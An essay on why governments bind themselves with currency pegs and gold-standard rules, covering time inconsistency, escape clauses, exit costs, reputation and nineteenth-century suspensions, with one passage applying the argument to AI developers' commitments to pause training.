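# Hard Currency Pegs as a Lesson for Rigid AI Commitments

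## Why governments tie their hands, and what an escape clause adds

A currency peg is a government's promise to keep its money at a fixed price, called the parity, in another currency or in gold. Governments have made such promises for more than two centuries. Some kept them for generations, others suspended them in wartime and resumed them afterwards, and a few held on until the peg collapsed and severely damaged the economy. These governments had to choose how hard to make the promise to break. People tend not to believe a promise that is easy to break, but one that is very hard to break can do great damage if it is broken anyway. AI companies, and the governments that want to restrain them, face a similar choice when they promise to pause or limit AI development.

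### Pegs, hard pegs and currency boards

A central bank keeps a peg by trading its currency at a fixed price, called the parity. If the parity is ten pesos to the dollar, the bank offers to buy and sell pesos at that price, and economists call the public's right to make the exchange convertibility. When more people want to sell pesos than to buy them, the bank buys the surplus with dollars from its reserves, which are its stock of foreign money and gold. Before the reserves run out, the bank can raise interest rates to make holding pesos more attractive, but this also raises borrowing costs at home. If the government does not want to accept those costs, it can devalue, which means moving to a parity at which the peso buys fewer dollars, or it can let the currency float and stop promising any price.

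With an ordinary peg, a finance minister can devalue over a weekend. A hard peg is one that law or institutions make difficult to leave. One form is the currency board, which may issue domestic money only against foreign reserves. At a parity of one to one, a board that holds ten billion dollars can have at most ten billion in local money outstanding. If people exchange a billion of it for dollars, the local money supply shrinks by a billion, and the board cannot print replacements for a government short of cash or a bank facing a run. A country can go further and adopt a foreign currency outright, which leaves it no money of its own to devalue.

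Governments give up so much freedom partly to make trade easier. In *The Gold Standard, Bretton Woods and Other Monetary Regimes*, Bordo lists lower transaction costs as a benefit of fixed rates. The drawback he lists is the swings in output and employment that can follow when wages and prices adjust slowly and the exchange rate cannot move. But he also treats a fixed rate as a commitment, a way for a government to stop itself from inflating. If traded goods cost about the same everywhere, a country's inflation is roughly foreign inflation plus the rate at which its own currency loses value. Pegging to a currency with stable prices keeps both close to zero for as long as the peg lasts.

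A government could promise low inflation in other ways, such as by setting up an independent central bank. Aizenman and Glick (2007) say in *Pegged Exchange Rate Regimes* that a peg is attractive because it is fairly easy to set up and anyone can see whether the government is keeping it. They add that many poorer countries lack the institutions and expertise to make their own promise of stable prices believable, so they borrow credibility from abroad.

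### Time inconsistency

Economists long had a simple argument against binding a government. A government with full discretion (the freedom to choose whatever looks best at each moment) can adopt any good policy and switch when another is better. Discretion therefore seemed to do at least as well as any rule, and Fischer (1988) describes this as the weak spot in the case for monetary rules until 1977.

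Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed where the argument fails. Their plainest example is a flood plain where it would be best for society if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But everyone can work out that once the houses are standing, the sensible thing will be to protect them. So people build houses, and then the army engineers build the levees. The government did what was best at each point given the situation, and the country still ended up with houses in a bad place and a large bill for flood defences.

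Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it, but a government that did this every time would soon see few new inventions. Hardly anyone proposes it, because people are used to asking which standing patent rule works best over the years. Kydland and Prescott thought it odd that economists did not ask the same about monetary policy.

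Time inconsistency means that the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. In the two-period version of the argument, people make decisions in the first period based on what they expect the government to do in the second. By the second period, people have already made those decisions, so a government choosing again ignores how expectations of its policy affected them. A planner choosing policy for both periods at the start would take that effect into account. The two would choose the same policy only if people's early decisions did not respond to expected policy, or if society were indifferent to how they responded.

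The problem arises because there is no way to make tomorrow's government take account of today's expectations. It doesn't depend on short-sightedness or bad faith, since Kydland and Prescott assume a policymaker who cares about the whole future and shares society's aims. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, says the surprising part is that the problem appears even in a society of identical households.

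### The inflation bias

A small model is enough to explain the monetary case. Workers and firms agree on wages for the year ahead, allowing for the inflation they expect, πᵉ. If actual inflation, π, is higher, labour is cheaper than either side expected, so firms hire more and output rises. A slump of size u lowers output by u. Output therefore differs from its sustainable level by π − πᵉ − u.

The government would like output to stand k above the sustainable level. Such a wish need not be foolish. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, trace it to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which leave people working less than would be best for everyone taken together. The government also dislikes inflation. Its loss for the year is

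L = ½π² + ½(π − πᵉ − u − k)²

The term ½π² is the loss from inflation, and the other term is the loss from missing the output target. For a country pegged to a currency with stable prices, π is also the rate of devaluation, so π = 0 means holding the parity.

Under discretion the government waits until wages are in place and any slump has arrived, and then picks the π that makes L smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

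π + (π − πᵉ − u − k) = 0, and so π = (πᵉ + u + k)/2

We can think of the sum A = πᵉ + u + k as the pressure on the government to inflate. Inflation is A/2, output misses its target by the other A/2, and the loss is A²/4.

People can do this calculation too. Ignoring slumps for now, if people expected zero inflation, the government would choose k/2, so they would be wrong. If they expected k/2, it would choose three quarters of k. The only expectation that comes true is πᵉ = k, at which the government chooses exactly k. Economists call this the inflation bias. With k = 2, the country has two per cent inflation every year but no extra jobs, because everyone expects the inflation. The yearly loss is 4. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same output and a loss of 2.

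*Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) gives two reasons a government is tempted to create surprise inflation: to raise employment and to reduce the real value of its debt. In 1981 the United States had about $1 trillion of debt outstanding, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the Treasury, more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve brought in that year by creating money. Lenders anticipate this and ask for higher interest.

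So far the case for binding is complete: the rule gives lower inflation at no cost. It stays complete only while nothing goes wrong.

### What a slump does to the rule

With k still at 2, each year has a 0.1 probability of a slump of u = 6. Otherwise, u = 0.

Under discretion, expected inflation is k plus the average slump, so πᵉ = 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. In a normal year the pressure is 2.6 + 2 = 4.6 and the loss is 4.6²/4 = 5.29. In a slump the pressure is 10.6 and the loss is 28.09. Weighting the two losses by their probabilities gives an expected loss of about 7.6.

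Under an unbreakable rule, the government keeps π at zero whatever happens, and people expect zero. The loss is ½(u + k)², which is 2 in a normal year and 32 in a slump, or 5.0 on average. The rule is still the better choice, but nearly two thirds of its expected loss comes from the one year in ten when there is a slump and the government can't respond.

An escape clause is a provision, written or understood, that lets the promiser depart from a rule in stated circumstances. Suppose the government holds π at zero in normal years and uses its discretion in the slump. People then expect one tenth of whatever inflation the slump will bring:

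πᵉ = 0.1 × (πᵉ + 6 + 2)/2, and so πᵉ = 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42

In the slump, the pressure is 8.42, inflation is 4.21 and the loss is 17.73. In a normal year, the government keeps inflation at zero while people expected 0.42, which lowers output a little, and the loss is ½(2.42)² = 2.93. The average loss over all years is about 4.4.

| Policy | Expected inflation | Loss, normal year | Loss, slump | Expected loss |
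|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2.60 | 5.29 | 28.09 | 7.57 |
| Unbreakable rule | 0 | 2.00 | 32.00 | 5.00 |
| Clause used only in the slump | 0.42 | 2.93 | 17.73 | 4.41 |
| Ideal rule, fixed in advance for every case | 0 | 2.69 | 17.69 | 4.19 |

In the slump column, full discretion does only slightly better than the rigid rule (28 against 32), because people already expect 2.6 per cent inflation and much of the actual inflation only matches that expectation. If a government inflates only in slumps, people expect inflation near zero, so inflation helps far more when a slump comes.

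The last row is a benchmark, an ideal rule that would set inflation at 2.7 per cent in the slump and *minus* 0.3 per cent in normal years, so that expected inflation is exactly zero. Barro and Gordon find the same pattern in their own model and describe it as biting the bullet, because the government accepts slightly painful policy in quiet times so that it can adopt generous policy in bad ones. No country is likely to write such a rule. Flood and Isard, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, point out in *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1988) that the public could hardly check whether the authorities were following a complicated conditional rule. They add that for rare events such as wars, commodity-price shocks and panics in asset markets, nobody knows enough beforehand to write down the right response. A simple rule with an escape clause gets most of the way to the ideal (4.41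 against 4.19), and people can see whether the government is keeping to it.

The escape clause is not always better than the unbreakable rule. If k rises from 2 to 6 and nothing else changes, the rule has an expected loss of 23.4, against 23.8 for the clause. When the standing temptation is strong, even a small expectation of inflation in normal years adds a lot to the expected loss. Flood and Isard generalize this comparison to shocks spread evenly between −U and U. With equal weights on output and inflation, they find that some mixture of rule and discretion beats both pure forms whenever k is smaller than U, that is, whenever the worst shock is larger than the standing temptation. If the worst shock is twice the temptation, the best mixture keeps the rule about 62 per cent of the time.

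### The exit cost

All this assumes that the government invokes the escape clause only in a slump. Left to itself, it would declare an emergency every year, because even in a normal year the pressure is 2.42 and inflating would cut the loss in half.

Flood and Isard deal with this by charging the policymaker a fixed cost for overriding the rule. Call it c. It might be a lost election, a humiliating round of hearings or a resignation. The government now compares two numbers. If it stays with the rule, π = 0 and the loss is ½A². If it leaves, it picks π = A/2 as before and the loss is A²/4, plus c. It leaves when

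½A² > A²/4 + c, which is to say when A = πᵉ + u + k > 2√c

A government therefore leaves only when the pressure exceeds 2√c. It meets half of that pressure with inflation, so inflation on leaving is at least √c. A higher exit cost makes breaks rarer and larger. With c = 4, the government leaves once the pressure passes 4, and the smallest devaluation is 2 per cent. With c = 16, those figures are 8 and 4, and with c = 36 they are 12 and 6.

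For a given slump and given expectations, a country that leaves the peg devalues by the same amount whether the exit cost c is 4 or 16. A higher cost prevents exits over small shocks, so the exits that occur are responses to bad ones. It also raises the damage a country will tolerate before it leaves. Just short of the threshold, the loss from holding on is 2c, while the loss after leaving would be c, excluding the exit cost.

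In the example, the government does not use the escape clause in normal years if c is above about 1.5, and it uses the clause in the slump if c is below about 17.7. For c between roughly 5.3 and 16, this is the only pattern that comes true if people expect it. Below that range, people's expectation of an exit can be enough to cause it, as in the self-fulfilling attacks on European currencies in 1992 and 1993.

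Much of the theoretical appeal of escape clauses depends on who bears the cost of an exit, c. The figure of 4.4 leaves c out, which is right if the cost falls only on the people in office. Flood and Isard assume this for simplicity. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, considers such a penalty indispensable, because to get the best result society has to punish the policymaker without punishing itself. His example is a salary cut that goes back into the public budget. Real exits seldom work this way. If an exit means failed banks and broken contracts, the public also bears c, one year in ten, and the clause beats the unbreakable rule only while 4.41 + 0.1c is less than 5.0, or c is less than about 5.9.

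Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, applies the same logic to a central banker instead of a rule. The design builds on the economist Kenneth Rogoff's idea that a government can lower expected inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker also does too little in a slump, so Lohmann lets the government dismiss the banker but suffer a penalty for doing so. The penalty makes dismissal not worthwhile in small slumps, but in extreme ones the threat is credible, and the banker gives way and accommodates the shock. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, summarise the result as a more than proportionate response to large disturbances. Because the threat of dismissal is enough to change the banker's policy, the escape clause can work without anybody formally invoking it.

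In practice, no one can calculate how large c should be. Flood and Isard suspect that only experiment can settle the question, and Obstfeld doubts that any society knows enough about its own economy to set a finely graded penalty. They agree that c should be high enough to protect the rule in ordinary years and low enough that the authorities will accept it in a disaster. Flood and Isard also warn against taking their result as permission to announce a rule and then ignore it. An escape clause only makes sense if the rule is precise and the authorities follow it in normal times.

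### What the model leaves out

Each year in this model begins with last year's slump over, wages adjusted, and the parity as suitable as it was on the first day. Under a real peg, problems can build up over time. If prices at home rise a little faster than prices abroad each year, the country's exports become steadily more expensive while the exchange rate stays fixed, and the eventual correction has to close the whole gap at once. People who trust the peg also borrow in foreign currency, so their debts grow in local terms when it breaks. The exit cost, which the model treats as a fixed number that somebody chose, therefore rises the longer the peg lasts and the more successful it is. Governments sometimes raise it on purpose, as Argentina did in the 1990s.

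There is some evidence that older pegs end worse. Aizenman and Glick compared exits between 1980 and 2001 and found that the longer a country had kept its peg, the weaker its growth after leaving. Among the cases they list, output fell by 6 per cent in Mexico in 1995, by 7 per cent in Thailand and Korea in 1998 and by more than 11 per cent in Argentina in 2002. Their explanation is close to the threshold result above. A firm monetary authority keeps the peg through moderate shocks and abandons it only after a very bad one, while the public, which would have preferred to adjust sooner, bears the losses. But the same correlation would appear if overvaluation and foreign debt built up over time, and a regression of growth on the length of the peg cannot distinguish the two explanations. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to bind itself, because if overvaluation and debt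 are the cause, keeping the peg makes its eventual failure worse, rather than just meaning that it fails only in very bad shocks. Probably both are at work. Even so, Aizenman and Glick hold that a firm peg can be worth choosing at the outset, since the gain from lower expected inflation comes early and the collapse, if it comes, comes late.

The model also assumes that everyone can tell a slump from a normal year. In the example, u is either 0 or 6 and nobody disputes which. A real government that wants to inflate has good reason to call a mild recession an emergency, and the public may not have the figures to contradict it. The model also assumes that the government goes back to the rule the year after. Bordo makes this return part of the definition of a contingent rule. The authority keeps to the parity except in a well-understood emergency, when it may suspend the parity and issue paper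 money, and it is expected to return to the *original* parity after a suitable delay. That expectation lets a government borrow and print on good terms during the emergency, and without it a suspension amounts to a default.

### Reputation instead of law

A government that values being believed might not need formal binding. Barro and Gordon worked out when concern for reputation is enough. In their model, people trust the government as long as it did what they expected the year before. If it surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate of inflation for one year, then trust it again.

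Their test also applies to the model here. In the version without slumps, with k = 2, if people expect zero, the government's loss is 2 if it keeps the promise and 1 if it cheats by choosing π = 1, so the temptation is 1. The punishment is a year of distrust, when the loss is 4 instead of 2. A government that values next year's losses at a fraction q of this year's will keep its word if 2q is at least 1, which means q must be at least one half. Most governments with a reasonable hope of staying in office should meet this condition.

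Barro and Gordon use a slightly different loss function, in which the benefit of surprise inflation does not taper off, so a promise of zero inflation is never quite credible. The lowest inflation rate that reputation can support is a fraction (1 − q)/(1 + q) of the discretionary rate. A patient government with q = 0.9 can promise about 5 per cent of the discretionary rate, which is close to the ideal. With q = 0.5 the fraction rises to a third, and a very impatient government can promise little better than what it would have done anyway.

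A promise of zero inflation is harder to keep in a slump. If people always expect zero inflation, the government's loss in the one-in-ten slump is 32 when it keeps the promise and 16 when it breaks it. Cheating therefore reduces its loss by 16, while one year of distrust adds only 7.57 − 5.00 = 2.57, so the government would cheat even if it didn't discount the future at all. Even if people never trusted it again, it would keep its word only with q above about 0.86. A reputation strong enough for ordinary years can thus fail in a slump, which is perhaps why promises that rest on reputation so often have an unwritten escape clause. Reputation is weaker still if the emergency itself makes the government impatient. Barro and Gordon expect q to be low in wartime and therefore predict high wartime inflation.

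Their argument does not determine how long distrust lasts, as they admit. One year, five years and forever are all consistent with rational behaviour, and each supports a different promise. The argument also needs a future without a known last day, because a government with nothing left to lose would break its promise at the end, and people who foresaw this would stop trusting it earlier. The more recent *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, by Halac and Yared, treats lapses as part of the promise. In their model, the central bank faces political pressure that the public cannot observe, and extreme pressure can lead to a temporary spell of high inflation. The threat of such a spell keeps the bank disciplined beforehand, and the prospect of returning to low inflation limits the spell.

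Duffy and Heinemann (2018) tested whether reputation works with real people by having laboratory participants play a repeated monetary-policy game, and concluded that it is a poor substitute for commitment. Letting the central bank announce its intentions, or making its policy transparent, had only small or passing effects. They were surprised to find that the commitment regime also cushioned supply shocks better than any of the discretionary ones, so flexibility brought no benefit. A laboratory game is short and the stakes are low, and reputations may need longer to form. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes that good intentions and openness can replace a rule. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, calculate that in a standard modern model of the economy, the welfare loss from a central bank's inability to commit is large. They disagree with economists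 who had come to regard the inflation bias as solved, on the view that central bankers who understand the harm of losing credibility will discipline themselves.

### The same problem outside money

Promises about AI fit the flood-plain example rather well, since nothing in it depends on money. Consider a developer that promises to stop training if a model reaches some dangerous capability, which people in the field call an if-then commitment. The promise is easy to make while the capability is years away, and others act on it. Legislators hold off, and researchers take jobs at the developer. By the time the capability arrives, those decisions have been made, the developer has spent the money, and a rival may be a few months behind. Continuing to train may then look like the best choice, even to people who made the promise sincerely, and outsiders can foresee this just as wage-setters can.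 The developer could use law, treaty or hardware to make the promise harder to abandon, but then it needs to know in advance which circumstances would justify abandoning it. Flood and Isard list "horizon-expanding inventions", along with wars and panics, among the events for which nobody can write the response beforehand. Some of the mistakes that AI promises are meant to prevent might also be irreversible, whereas a bad year for a currency ends and economists can at least estimate the damage afterwards.

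## Gold before 1914: suspending the promise and returning to it

Under the gold standard, a country defined its currency as a fixed weight of gold and promised to exchange its notes for gold at that price. Britain's parity dated from 1717 and lasted until 1931. The American price of $20.67 an ounce lasted from 1837 to 1933. Yet each country at one point stopped converting its notes for more than fifteen years and then returned to the old parity. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, Bordo and Kydland (1992) argue that gold was a contingent rule, meaning that the promise itself allowed a country to suspend conversion for a major war.

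They also state the rule formally. A country is off gold from the start of a war until *d* years after the war ends, with the same *d* for every war, and it is on gold the rest of the time. The delay gives the government time to bring prices back down. A government that stays off gold longer is using discretion, whatever reason it gives.

Bordo and Kydland think government debt was the main reason some countries kept to gold for so long. Take a one-year bond that promises £100. If lenders can earn an interest rate r elsewhere and expect to lose a share δ of the bond's value to default or inflation, they will pay 100 × (1 − δ)/(1 + r) for it. With r at 5 per cent, the bond sells for about £95 if they expect to lose nothing and about £76 if they expect to lose a fifth. To raise £100 million for a war, a trusted government has to promise £105 million and a distrusted one £131 million. After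 the war, the trusted government already has the money and could avoid a painful deflation by staying on paper money. But if lenders still remembered this in the next war, it would have to promise them more.

### When a suspension is excusable

In *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule* ("specie" means gold or silver coin), Bordo and Schwartz (1994) argue that for the public to accept a suspension as part of the rule, the emergency must be one that people can recognise and that the monetary authorities did not cause. War meets this test fairly well because, although a government can start one, hardly anyone suspects it of doing so to leave the gold standard. Bordo and Schwartz also accept a banking panic or a collapse in export prices as a possible excuse. But a government that cites a panic is more likely to arouse suspicion, because outsiders find it hard to tell whether the panic came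 from abroad or from the central bank's own loose lending.

The list of excuses also has to be short because, as Flood and Isard noted, the public can hardly check a complicated rule. Returning at a lower parity breaks the promise, and so does repeatedly postponing the return. The model in the previous section assumed that everyone can tell a slump from a normal year. A major war comes closer to meeting that assumption than any other excuse a treasury is likely to give.

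### Britain, 1797 to 1821

On 26 February 1797, during the war with revolutionary France, the British government released the Bank of England from its duty to pay gold for its notes. The order recommended resumption by 24 June, but the Bank did not resume payment until 1821. O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Danger to the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street?*, summarise the usual explanation for the suspension: the state needed money for the war, France was going back to metallic money, people had lost confidence in the provincial banks, and a landing of French troops in Wales set off a run on the Bank.

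During the war the Bank lent freely to the government, and the pound fell against foreign currencies. Consumer prices peaked in 1813 at well over 50 percent above their 1797 level. In 1810 a parliamentary committee's Bullion Report blamed the depreciation on the Bank's note issue and recommended resuming gold payments within two years, even if the war continued. Ministers refused. They avoided saying that the war required paper money because, Bordo and Kydland report, they feared the admission would weaken confidence in the pound. They disputed that the pound had depreciated, and also listed causes other than the note issue for the depreciation.

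Lenders still had good reasons to expect a return to gold. Between 1793 and 1815, taxes paid for 58 per cent of wartime spending, bonds for 40.5 per cent and new money for only 1.5 per cent. A government that meant to stay on paper would probably have printed far more. O'Brien and Palma credit the reputation the Bank had built over a century of prudent dealings with the Treasury. The World Economic Forum's *Unconventional monetary policy* (2016) emphasises taxes, arguing that people believed the state's promise to repay the Bank because the state could raise a lot of revenue, including from a new income tax. Both explanations seem right, since the Bank could withdraw its notes only if the government paid back what it had borrowed.

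France had no such reputation. It had defaulted on its debts after the American War of Independence and destroyed its paper currency during the Revolution. Napoleon restored a metallic standard in 1803, but Bordo and Schwartz report that France still had to pay for its wars mainly through taxes because it had lost its credibility through earlier defaults.

The Bank did not resume gold payments when peace came in 1815. The authorities set resumption for 1816 and then for 1818, but each time the Bank asked for a postponement, citing an unfavourable exchange rate. Bordo and Kydland count these delays as discretion and think each one made the public doubt that the government would ever resume. In July 1819 Parliament passed an act that set a timetable. From February 1820 the Bank would sell gold bars at a price above the old parity, then lower the price in stages, and by May 1823 it would redeem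 its notes in full. The government also agreed to retire its securities held by the Bank so that the Bank could reduce its note issue, and the Bank resumed full redemption two years ahead of schedule.

Prices had to fall for the old parity to hold, and by the early 1820s most of the wartime rise had been reversed. When prices fall by a third, a farmer with a fixed debt has to sell 50 percent more grain to repay it, and the lender gains what the farmer loses. Agricultural interests and the manufacturing district around Birmingham therefore pressed Parliament to resume gold payments at a lower parity, but they failed. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the limited franchise helped to defeat them.

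### The United States, 1862 to 1879

The American government had planned to pay for the Civil War by taxing and borrowing, but within a year it had suspended gold payments and was printing notes called greenbacks. Congress presumed the notes would one day be convertible into gold but set no date or terms. New money paid for 18 per cent of the Union's war spending, twelve times the British share. Wholesale prices roughly doubled, and at the low point in 1864 a greenback dollar bought less than 40 cents' worth of gold.

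Congress began its return to gold promptly, with an act in April 1866 to withdraw greenbacks gradually. Prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the act in February 1868. For the next seven years policy went back and forth. In 1869 Congress promised to repay its bonds in gold. The Supreme Court ruled in 1870 that the greenback laws were unconstitutional, then reversed itself in 1871. In 1873 the Treasury put $26 million of retired greenbacks back into circulation. In 1875 an outgoing Republican Congress passed the Resumption Act by a majority of one, setting 1 January 1879 as the date for returning to gold. The presidential election of 1876 was partly about resumption, and the hard-money candidate, Rutherford Hayes, won it by one electoral vote.

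Investors seem to have expected the United States to return to gold, even though its conduct didn't look much like following a rule. They accepted a lower yield on bonds that paid in greenbacks than on bonds that paid in gold, which makes sense only if they thought greenbacks would gain value. Bordo and Kydland cite work by the economist Charles Calomiris, who compared greenbacks' expected and actual gains for each half-year from 1869 to 1878. The two were close except in early 1869, when Congress made its promise about the bonds, and in early 1876, when the coming election put resumption in doubt. This is good evidence for the 1870s, but it doesn't show what people expected in 1862, when they first took the notes.

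Wholesale prices fell by about half between the end of the war and 1879. Debtors bore much of the cost, and some Midwestern manufacturers also wanted a cheaper dollar. Some opponents of quick resumption accepted the old parity but wanted to wait until the economy had grown enough to need all the money in circulation. After resumption, the argument turned to whether the government should coin silver as well. By 1893 the Treasury had bought so much silver that convertibility into gold was in some danger, though one estimate put the probability of a speculative attack at only about 6 per cent.

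### The Treasury letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866

Between 1821 and 1914, the Bank of England always paid gold for its notes. But the government three times allowed it to break a different rule, the limit on notes not backed by gold. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 let the Bank issue £14 million of notes against securities and required gold for every note beyond that. The Act also split the Bank into an Issue Department, which held the gold, and a Banking Department, which made loans and kept its own reserve of notes.

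Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, explain how the limit made panics worse. In a panic everyone wanted Bank of England notes, and traders got them by borrowing from the Banking Department. The department could run out of notes while the Issue Department still held plenty of gold, and the Act forbade the Bank to print more. As its reserve of notes shrank, people hurried to borrow while they still could.

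This happened in October 1847, after a fall in the price of corn had ruined speculators and some of the firms that lent to them. City firms asked for relief, and on 25 October the Prime Minister and the Chancellor of the Exchequer wrote to the Bank's governors. They allowed the Bank to lend more, at no less than 8 per cent. They also promised to indemnify it if it exceeded the legal limit, provided it kept no profit from doing so. The panic ended almost immediately, and the Bank never had to exceed the limit.

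The letter of 12 November 1857 followed a collapse in trade with the United States and a string of bank failures. Hansard records the detailed account that the Chancellor, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, gave Parliament. The Bank had raised its interest rate from 6 to 10 per cent in a month, and the Banking Department was down to £957,000 in notes. The government again authorised an excess issue, this time with a minimum rate of 10 per cent, and the Bank immediately transferred £2 million of extra notes to the Banking Department. The excess in the hands of the public reached £928,000 on 20 November and was gone by 1 December. Relief was slower than in 1847, when, according to Lewis, the worst had passed before the letter went out. In 1857 the Bank's London lending kept growing for another two weeks, from about £7 million to £12 million.

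On 11 May 1866, after the discount house Overend Gurney failed, the Bank's reserve fell in one day from nearly £6 million to a little over £3 million. That evening, according to Hansard, the Chancellor, William Gladstone, announced a letter substantially the same as the earlier two. Ministers told the Bank not to hesitate to issue notes beyond the legal limit if it kept to its usual prudent rules and found that legitimate commerce needed them, and they promised to ask Parliament immediately for approval. They again set a minimum rate of 10 per cent, a restriction that one member said in Parliament had been much commented on.

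The Bank narrowly stayed within the limit. It lent £12,225,000 in five days, according to Gladstone's figures in Hansard, and its reserve of notes fell to £730,830. Bordo and Kydland say that the announcement alone was enough to calm the panic. But The Spectator's *As we expected last week, the Government empowered the Directors*, written within days of the letter, reports that earlier suspensions of the Act had nearly stopped the demand for loans and that this one had not. In August the 10 per cent rate was still in force and was severely restricting ordinary trade. A column from that month, which The Spectator (1966) reprinted a century later, complains that people on the Continent refused to believe that England was still paying gold. Ministers had been careful to relax only the limit on notes, but foreigners thought they had ended convertibility.

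### The argument over writing the clause down

After 1847 everyone could see that ministers would set the Act aside in a bad enough panic, and Parliament could have written that into the law. Sir Robert Peel, who had introduced the Act as Prime Minister, had considered the possibility from the start. William Cotton, Governor of the Bank in 1844, told a parliamentary committee in 1848 that he and Peel had discussed it fully. According to Cotton, Peel said that a crisis might come despite every precaution, and that if somebody then had to "assume a grave responsibility", he thought men would be found to do it. In the Commons in 1847, Peel argued that no law could foresee or provide for a panic, so the government had to use its discretion.

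Critics disliked how loose this was. In the 1857 debate in Hansard, one member protested that ministers had asked the Bank to violate an Act of Parliament and commit a misdemeanour, and that the House was about to excuse it on very slender evidence. Sir Henry Willoughby, in Hansard's *Bank Issues Indemnity Bill*, objected that the Bank could now issue notes without limit for nearly three months as long as it charged 10 per cent. In Hansard for June 1866, another member had to ask Gladstone whether the Bank would lose its permission if it cut its rate below 10 per cent.

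By leaving the clause out, Peel made sure that ministers who suspended the rule would have to explain themselves to Parliament and might have to ask for an indemnity. This is close to the penalty for exit in Flood and Isard's model, and it fell on the people in office, as the theory says it should. But nobody could be certain a letter would come, and that uncertainty helped drive the scramble for notes. The uncertainty diminished with each letter. Lewis called 1847 a precedent "of the utmost authority", and Huang and Thomas think that in 1878 and 1890 the expectation of a letter was probably enough to keep the pressure off the Bank's reserve.

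The condition that the Bank should not profit seems to have had little effect. Huang and Thomas found no evidence that the Bank ever handed its crisis profits to the government, and its dividends usually rose after a crisis. Still, the Bank seems to have used its freedom sensibly. For *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*, Anson, Bholat and colleagues went through its daily ledgers and found that it broadly followed the journalist Walter Bagehot's advice to lend freely in a panic, at a high rate and against good security.

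Sweden's promise was much harder to change. Its constitution guaranteed convertibility into gold, and amending that guarantee took two votes of parliament with an election in between. When war came in 1914, the central bank suspended convertibility, in breach of the constitution.

### Who left gold and who came back

Bordo and Schwartz extended the history to 21 countries, classing Britain, France, Germany and the United States as the core and the other 17 as peripheral. Before 1914 the core countries left gold for long only during war or revolution, and they returned at the old parity. Ten of the peripheral countries (Australia, Canada, the four Nordic countries, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Japan) did about as well once they had joined gold, holding their parities until the First World War. The other seven did not do as well. The economic historian Lawrence Officer counts just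 three years on gold before 1914 for Chile and fewer than ten for Brazil.

| Country | Left gold or silver | Occasion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1797 | War, run on the Bank | 1821, old parity |
| United States | 1862 | Civil War | 1879, old parity |
| France | 1848 | Revolution | 1850, old parity |
| France | 1870 | War with Prussia | 1878, old parity |
| Italy | 1866 | War with Austria, budget deficits | 1884, old parity |
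| Italy | 1894 | Budget deficits, unlawful note issues | Not before 1914 |
| Argentina | 1885 | Budget deficits, financial crisis in Europe | 1899, lower parity |
| Chile | 1878 | Bank runs | 1895, lower parity |
| Chile | 1898 | Rumours of war, bank run | Not before 1914 |
| Brazil | 1889 | Republican revolution | 1906, new parity |
| Greece | 1885 | Loss of gold | 1910 |
| Portugal | 1891 | Loss of access to foreign loans | Not before 1914 |
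| Spain | 1883 | Loss of gold | Never |

If the thesis is right, countries that kept to the rule should have borrowed on better terms. Italy's record seems to support this only in part. Bordo and Kydland compare the yields on Italian and French government bonds, allowing for changes in the exchange rate. Italy paid a premium of more than 2 percentage points a year while it was off gold from 1866 to 1883, and close to nothing while it was on gold from 1884 to 1894. After it left again, the premium went back to about 2 points, but from 1902 it was only half a point, even though Italy had not restored convertibility. By then the budget was often in surplus and the lira was close to its old parity. Lenders apparently cared at least as much about how Italy managed its finances as about whether it was formally on gold.

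Bordo and Schwartz looked at how much investors in London actually paid for new securities, instead of at interest rates. The United States raised more while it was off gold, about $119 million a year at constant prices from 1865 to 1878, compared with $98 million from 1879 to 1914. Argentina raised more on average while on gold, but it also had a boom in the late 1880s with an inconvertible peso. News seems to have mattered, since the largest increase in American borrowing came in the two years after the Resumption Act. Bordo and Schwartz say more systematic work is needed to separate the effect of gold from that of a growing economy. They also note that Chile doesn't fit their theory well, because it borrowed in sterling at prevailing rates while its own currency was inconvertible.

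### Was there really a rule?

Bordo and Kydland may have taken the governments that went back to gold and called what they did a rule. Neither the British order of 1797 nor the American greenback laws limited how long the suspension could last after the war. The delays also varied widely, from six years after the end of the war in Britain to seven in France and fourteen in the United States, whereas the formal version of the rule has the same delay for every war. The thesis may also be impossible to disprove, if every return confirms the rule and every postponement is a lapse into discretion.

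Bordo and Kydland admit that it is hard to tell a suspension under a contingent rule from a change of regime. They suggest looking at official statements, parliamentary debates, how often a country suspended, and what investors did with their money. This evidence supports treating Britain's suspension as one under a contingent rule. The original order anticipated resumption within months, and for most of the following decades people argued about when to return to gold, not whether. That evidence dates from the period itself, so it doesn't rely on hindsight. The American case is weaker because, although investors believed in resumption by the 1870s, Congress had already abandoned one plan for it and passed the next by a single vote. Bordo and Kydland also checked whether inflation tended to persist, as it would if people had stopped expecting prices to come back down. They found little persistence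 except in the greenback period, and say that the test is not powerful.

Another explanation is that countries returned to gold where creditors had enough political support. Bordo and Kydland mention this in a footnote as complementary to their own account, but it may be the more important of the two. British creditors faced a small and mostly well-off electorate, while American creditors faced a much larger one and nearly lost. A promise that depends on such support can still be sincere, but it is only as secure as the political position of the people who want it kept.

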